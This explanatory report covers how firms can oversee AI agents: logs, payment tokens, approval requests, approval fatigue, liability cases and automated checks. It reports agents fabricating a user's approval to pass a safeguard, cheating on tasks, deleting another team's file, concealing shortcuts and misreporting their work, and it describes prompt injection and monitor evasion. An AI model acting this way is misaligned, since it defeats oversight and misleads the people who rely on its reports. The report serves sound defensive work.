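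Logs can help a firm work out what an attacker took and whom it has to warn, though they don't prevent the attack. The attackers in the Drift case deleted some of the jobs they had used to extract data, but Google's researchers found that the underlying logs were intact, so the affected companies could still check what had happened. This works only if the agent's account can't alter the log. A good log includes each tool call, the records it read or changed, and whether the software allowed the call.

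Logs also need monitoring. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can find an attack by reading long tool histories, so software should flag unusual patterns, such as an agent exporting 5,000 contacts when it normally reads 20. Detailed logs create another store of private data to protect.

Undo can repair much of the damage inside the account if the agent has no permission to delete permanently, but it can't recall information that has left the company. Holding outgoing mail for, say, ten minutes helps a little because it gives an alarm time to work before the message is sent. That delay hardly matters for an invoice but could be irritating in the middle of a negotiation.

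Requiring a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it can also stop an attack, provided the person sees and reads what the agent will actually send.

### Limits on payments

A card number is a poor credential for an agent, because anyone who has it can usually pay any shop any amount until the card expires. Malicious instructions on a product page could trick the agent into entering the number on the wrong site, and a thief who finds it in the agent's logs could spend money with it.

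An agent can instead pay with a token that works only under set conditions. Stripe, a payment company, introduced one with OpenAI in September 2025, when ChatGPT began to offer purchases inside a conversation. Once the user approves a purchase, Stripe issues a token that only one seller can charge, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller never sees the card number. Stripe, not the model, enforces these limits, so text on a web page can't change them.

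Suppose an office manager wants toner for no more than $120 from the usual supplier by Friday. The token can enforce the price limit, the supplier and the deadline, but not which product the agent buys. If the agent orders the wrong cartridge from that supplier for $90, the payment goes through. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in the same month, adds a signed record of what the user authorised, which should help settle who was at fault.

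An agent that buys regularly needs a limit on total spending as well as on each purchase. With a limit of $200 per order and no limit on the total, 30 bad orders could cost $6,000. Adding a monthly cap of $500 would limit losses to $500 a month. Many business cards already let a company set both limits and restrict the type of shop, without any special protocol for agents.

Tight spending limits cause some purchases to fail. Delivery or tax may push a good order a few dollars over the maximum, and hotels often charge a deposit on top of the price. The user can leave a small margin in the limit, or accept that the agent will sometimes come back with a question. The agent also needs authorisation for each new supplier, so it can't buy elsewhere at a better price without asking.

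### Treating models as insiders

Companies have long used most of these protections with employees. They limit what employees can access, record what they do and require a second signature on large payments, because even a trusted employee can make a mistake or fall for a fraud. Nadella's essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) argues that companies should treat AI models the same way, because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to a specific cause, as a programmer can with ordinary code, and because a model provider's assurances don't relieve the company using the model of responsibility. The argument doesn't assume that models are malicious.

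He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In practice, a company could buy its model from one firm but set permissions, keep logs and test the whole system itself. He also wants an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. Such a brake could have helped Summer Yue when her agent began deleting email.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 gives a good reason to keep controls outside the model. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of the user approving it that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and its automated checks blocked several of them. The software should have taken the approval directly from the user, because an approval requirement gives little protection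 if the agent can report the approval itself.

Nadella also recommends that models check one another, but warns that this can leave a company with one opaque system monitoring another. The contest results support the warning, because the same template worked on nine models, so a second model may well miss the attack that fooled the first. A fixed rule, such as a spending cap, doesn't have that weakness.

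Microsoft sells software for managing agents, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice. The comparison with employees also has limits. Thousands of companies may run the same model with the same weakness, so a fraudster can send a message that works on one of them to all the others within minutes, whereas a fraudster who deceives one accountant has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. An agent also works much faster than a dishonest employee could, so a firm that copies its staff permissions for its agents should set lower limits on how many records an agent can read, or messages it can send, in an hour.

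## When should a person approve an agent's actions, and does approval work?

A person should approve an action when a mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo. Routine approval works badly because people who get many requests soon accept nearly all of them. In an experiment with more than 1,000 testers, most approved a clearly dangerous action.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
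|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Nothing happens without a person's consent | Slow, and attention fades |
| Approve only risky actions | Fewer requests, and more important ones | Somebody has to define "risky" in advance |
| Review everything afterwards | The agent never waits | Too late for an email that has gone out |
| Check a random sample afterwards | Cheap, and shows how often the agent is wrong | Misses most individual errors |

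A firm can oversee some actions more closely than others. It might let an agent correct customers' phone numbers without approval and have a person check a sample of the changes each week, but require approval before the agent issues a refund.

### When a review pays for itself

Let $c$ be the share of errors that the reviewer catches, $e$ the agent's error rate, $L$ the average loss from an error and $r$ the cost of one review. Reviewing an action pays when

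$$c \times e \times L > r$$

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its actions wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Each review costs $1, or about a minute and a half of an employee's time at $40 an hour. Review then pays if

$$L > \frac{1}{0.70 \times 0.02} \approx \$71$$

The loss from a mistake is the cost of correcting it, which can be very different from the price of the order. If an agent orders $300 of the wrong toner and the supplier charges $15 to take it back, the order wasn't worth reviewing. An email with the wrong delivery date may lose a customer, even though it's free to send.

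Only the loss that a review can prevent should count toward its benefit. If a check the next day can recover only half of the loss, it is worth its cost only when the possible loss is above $143. A wrong CRM entry is usually easy to reverse, so checking it later is almost as good as requiring approval first.

Review also delays actions, and the reviewer may wrongly reject good ones. A supplier's offer may expire while the agent waits for an answer.

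### Where the calculation can mislead

A few disasters can account for most of the average loss. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub. A language model rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of them and severe in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people probably post about the worst incidents, so an office should expect different percentages.

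But suppose 3.4% of an agent's errors were severe, and each severe error cost $10,000. The severe errors alone would add $340 to the average loss per error, almost five times the $71 threshold. A firm that had seen only 20 errors would have an even chance of having seen no severe ones, and might conclude that its agent's mistakes are cheap. Sorting actions by the worst harm they could plausibly cause is better than relying on an average of past losses.

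Under the rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000 is also no worse than a certain loss of $100. A small firm that couldn't survive the larger loss should review such actions even when review isn't worthwhile under the rule, for the same reason that it buys fire insurance.

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's error rate, which is usually unknown. If the other figures stay the same, review pays above $286 when the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time and above $14 when it is wrong 10% of the time. Checking a random sample of the agent's actions can narrow down the rate. An agent with a 2% error rate would get through 150 checks without an error only about 5% of the time, so 150 correct actions suggest that the true rate is lower. The firm has to repeat the sampling when the agent's maker changes the model.

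Firms rarely know what share of errors their reviewers catch. They can find out by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong request that the software won't carry out even if someone approves it.

If an action can't be undone, checking it afterward can only reveal the damage. Such actions may be rare: Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those calls would ask once every 125 calls, but an assistant that mostly sends email would have to ask far more often.

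### Who answers for what an agent says or buys

An agent can also create legal obligations for its user. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

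In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

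The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and such tribunals are unlikely to write the rules on corporate liability for AI, according to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication. The decision also rests on the finding that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that regularly checked its chatbot's answers might have a better defence.

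*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich went further in June 2026, holding Google directly liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. A warning at the bottom of an agent's emails that AI makes mistakes may therefore do little to protect a firm from liability.

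China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026, when it dismissed a lawsuit from a chatbot user. The chatbot had given him false information about a university campus, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG says the ruling means that an AI system can't act as anyone's legal representative and that its invented promises don't bind the provider. Sixth Tone reports that the court also noted the developer hadn't authorised the system to express intent on the developer's behalf.

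The Hangzhou case concerned a general-purpose chatbot, whereas a business agent's job often includes quoting prices or granting refunds. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes between an agent's actual authority, which comes from its instructions, and its apparent authority, which depends on what the company's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer service role may well have apparent authority. If the company limits its agent to 10% discounts and the agent offers 30%, the customer may be able to insist on the 30% because they couldn't have known about the limit. Software that blocks the offer before the customer sees it avoids the dispute.

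Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A firm therefore can't get out of a purchase just by showing that nobody approved it.

The firm shouldn't count on the agent's maker being held responsible either. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled that the person who directs an agent to enter a password-protected website is the one responsible, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). That ruling is about website access, and it was still unsettled in June who pays when an agent that browses and buys harms consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

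These cases matter when deciding whether to require approval, because an agent can make the same commitment many times. If a chatbot gave 300 customers the advice that Moffatt got, and all of them were awarded the same damages, the company would owe about C$195,000. Approving 300 conversations one by one would be impractical, but a person can approve the wording of the refund policy once and have the agent quote it.

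### How people approve in practice

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned off all requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

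Most of the requests were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

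This decline is called approval fatigue. If 49 requests out of 50 are fine, reading them carefully almost never changes the answer, so people stop reading. A more reliable agent can make the problem worse, because the reviewer has even less reason to expect an error.

With an error rate of 2% and a cost of $1 per review, the testers' results would change the threshold a great deal:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Review pays above |
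|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the first calculation | 70% | $71 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $294 |
| All testers | 13.6% | $368 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $1,000 |

A tired reviewer also spends less time on each request. A three-second approval click costs only about three cents, so it can pay for itself even if it catches almost no errors. When an error would cost $1,000, the click saves an average of 97 cents per action after its own cost, while a careful review saves $13.

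The experiment probably understates how carefully people check their own work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also uses the result to argue for a feature it sells. A manager will surely read an email going to her biggest client under her own name more closely than a tester reads a shell command. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with office agents.

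Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the usage logs that Anthropic analysed, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

Watching suits email much less than programming, because by the time the user notices a wrong recipient the message has gone.

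People also supervise agents less on complex tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. This is probably partly because long tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one.

### What makes a request easy to check

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting. In some of those rejections, users must be changing their minds rather than catching errors. Still, a plan is much easier to judge than a command, because it describes the work in terms of what the user wanted. The user also sees it while still thinking about the task.

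Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so an expensive step may need its own request. A useful request shows exactly what will happen and includes the facts the user needs to judge it. "Send invitation to Maria?" is almost impossible to check. If the request also shows Maria's surname, company and full address, and that the user has never written to her before, the user can easily tell if the agent has chosen the wrong Maria.

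For a purchase, an approval request should show the product, quantity, delivery address and total price, including tax and delivery. For a change to a customer record, it should show the old and new values side by side. The software should take these details from the pending tool call. If the agent writes the description, it may describe a different action from the one the user is approving.

Similar actions are easier to check together. If an agent has written 40 follow-up emails from one template, the user can read the template once and then scan a table of names, companies and prices. A quote of $9,000 stands out in a column of quotes around $900, but it would be easy to miss when reading the emails one by one.

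### Why the agent's own report can't replace a check

An agent's own account of whether it did the job properly can be unreliable, although asking for one would take much less work than having a person check. As described earlier, agents sometimes report tasks as complete when they aren't. Some also take forbidden shortcuts and leave them out of their reports.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks how AI models behave in the company's tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating can mean tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

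| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would not have noticed the problem.

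Small differences in the table mean little because each scenario variant was repeated only five times. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also don't predict how often an agent would cheat in a particular office, where there may be fewer shortcuts. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

However, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, and ability scores don't reveal it. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest success rate of the 16 systems on Salesforce's test of customer records, at a fraction of the price of Claude Opus 5. A firm that chose it for those reasons would have particular reason to check its work.

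Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which every model sometimes tried to cheat. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

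Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The catalogue covers only known cases, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

The check therefore has to use evidence that the agent can't write, such as the payment record for a refund, or the calendar entry and guest list for a meeting. Software can do many of these checks at almost no cost, which leaves people to judge what can't be settled from records, such as whether the refund was a good idea.

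### The case for fewer approvals

Anthropic argues that an automated check is safer than asking the user to approve every action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second program checks each action and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The human testers caught only six that it missed, which would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. At Anthropic, the check also stopped an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control.

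If such a check removed 89% of an agent's errors, the error rate in the earlier calculation would fall from 2% to 0.22%. A $1 human review that catches 70% of the remaining errors would then save money only when an error would cost more than about $650. Fewer interruptions also let the agent finish long tasks while its user does something else, and they give people less reason to turn off every safeguard.

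In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A firm that wants Claude to ask before sending email should check this setting.

This argument is weak because the 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, while many office mistakes look harmless. An invitation to the wrong Maria is an ordinary calendar event, and a quote based on last year's price list is an ordinary email. The user may spot either mistake at once, but an automated check will miss it unless the right answer is in the records it can access. Anthropic has published no figure for mistakes of this kind.

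The check also let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

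The evidence gives good reason to stop asking for approval of harmless actions, but little reason to stop asking about a contract or a large payment. Fewer requests should help people notice the bad ones, since the testers caught more of them early in a session. Even then they caught only 17%, so the remaining requests also need to show clearly what the agent is about to do.
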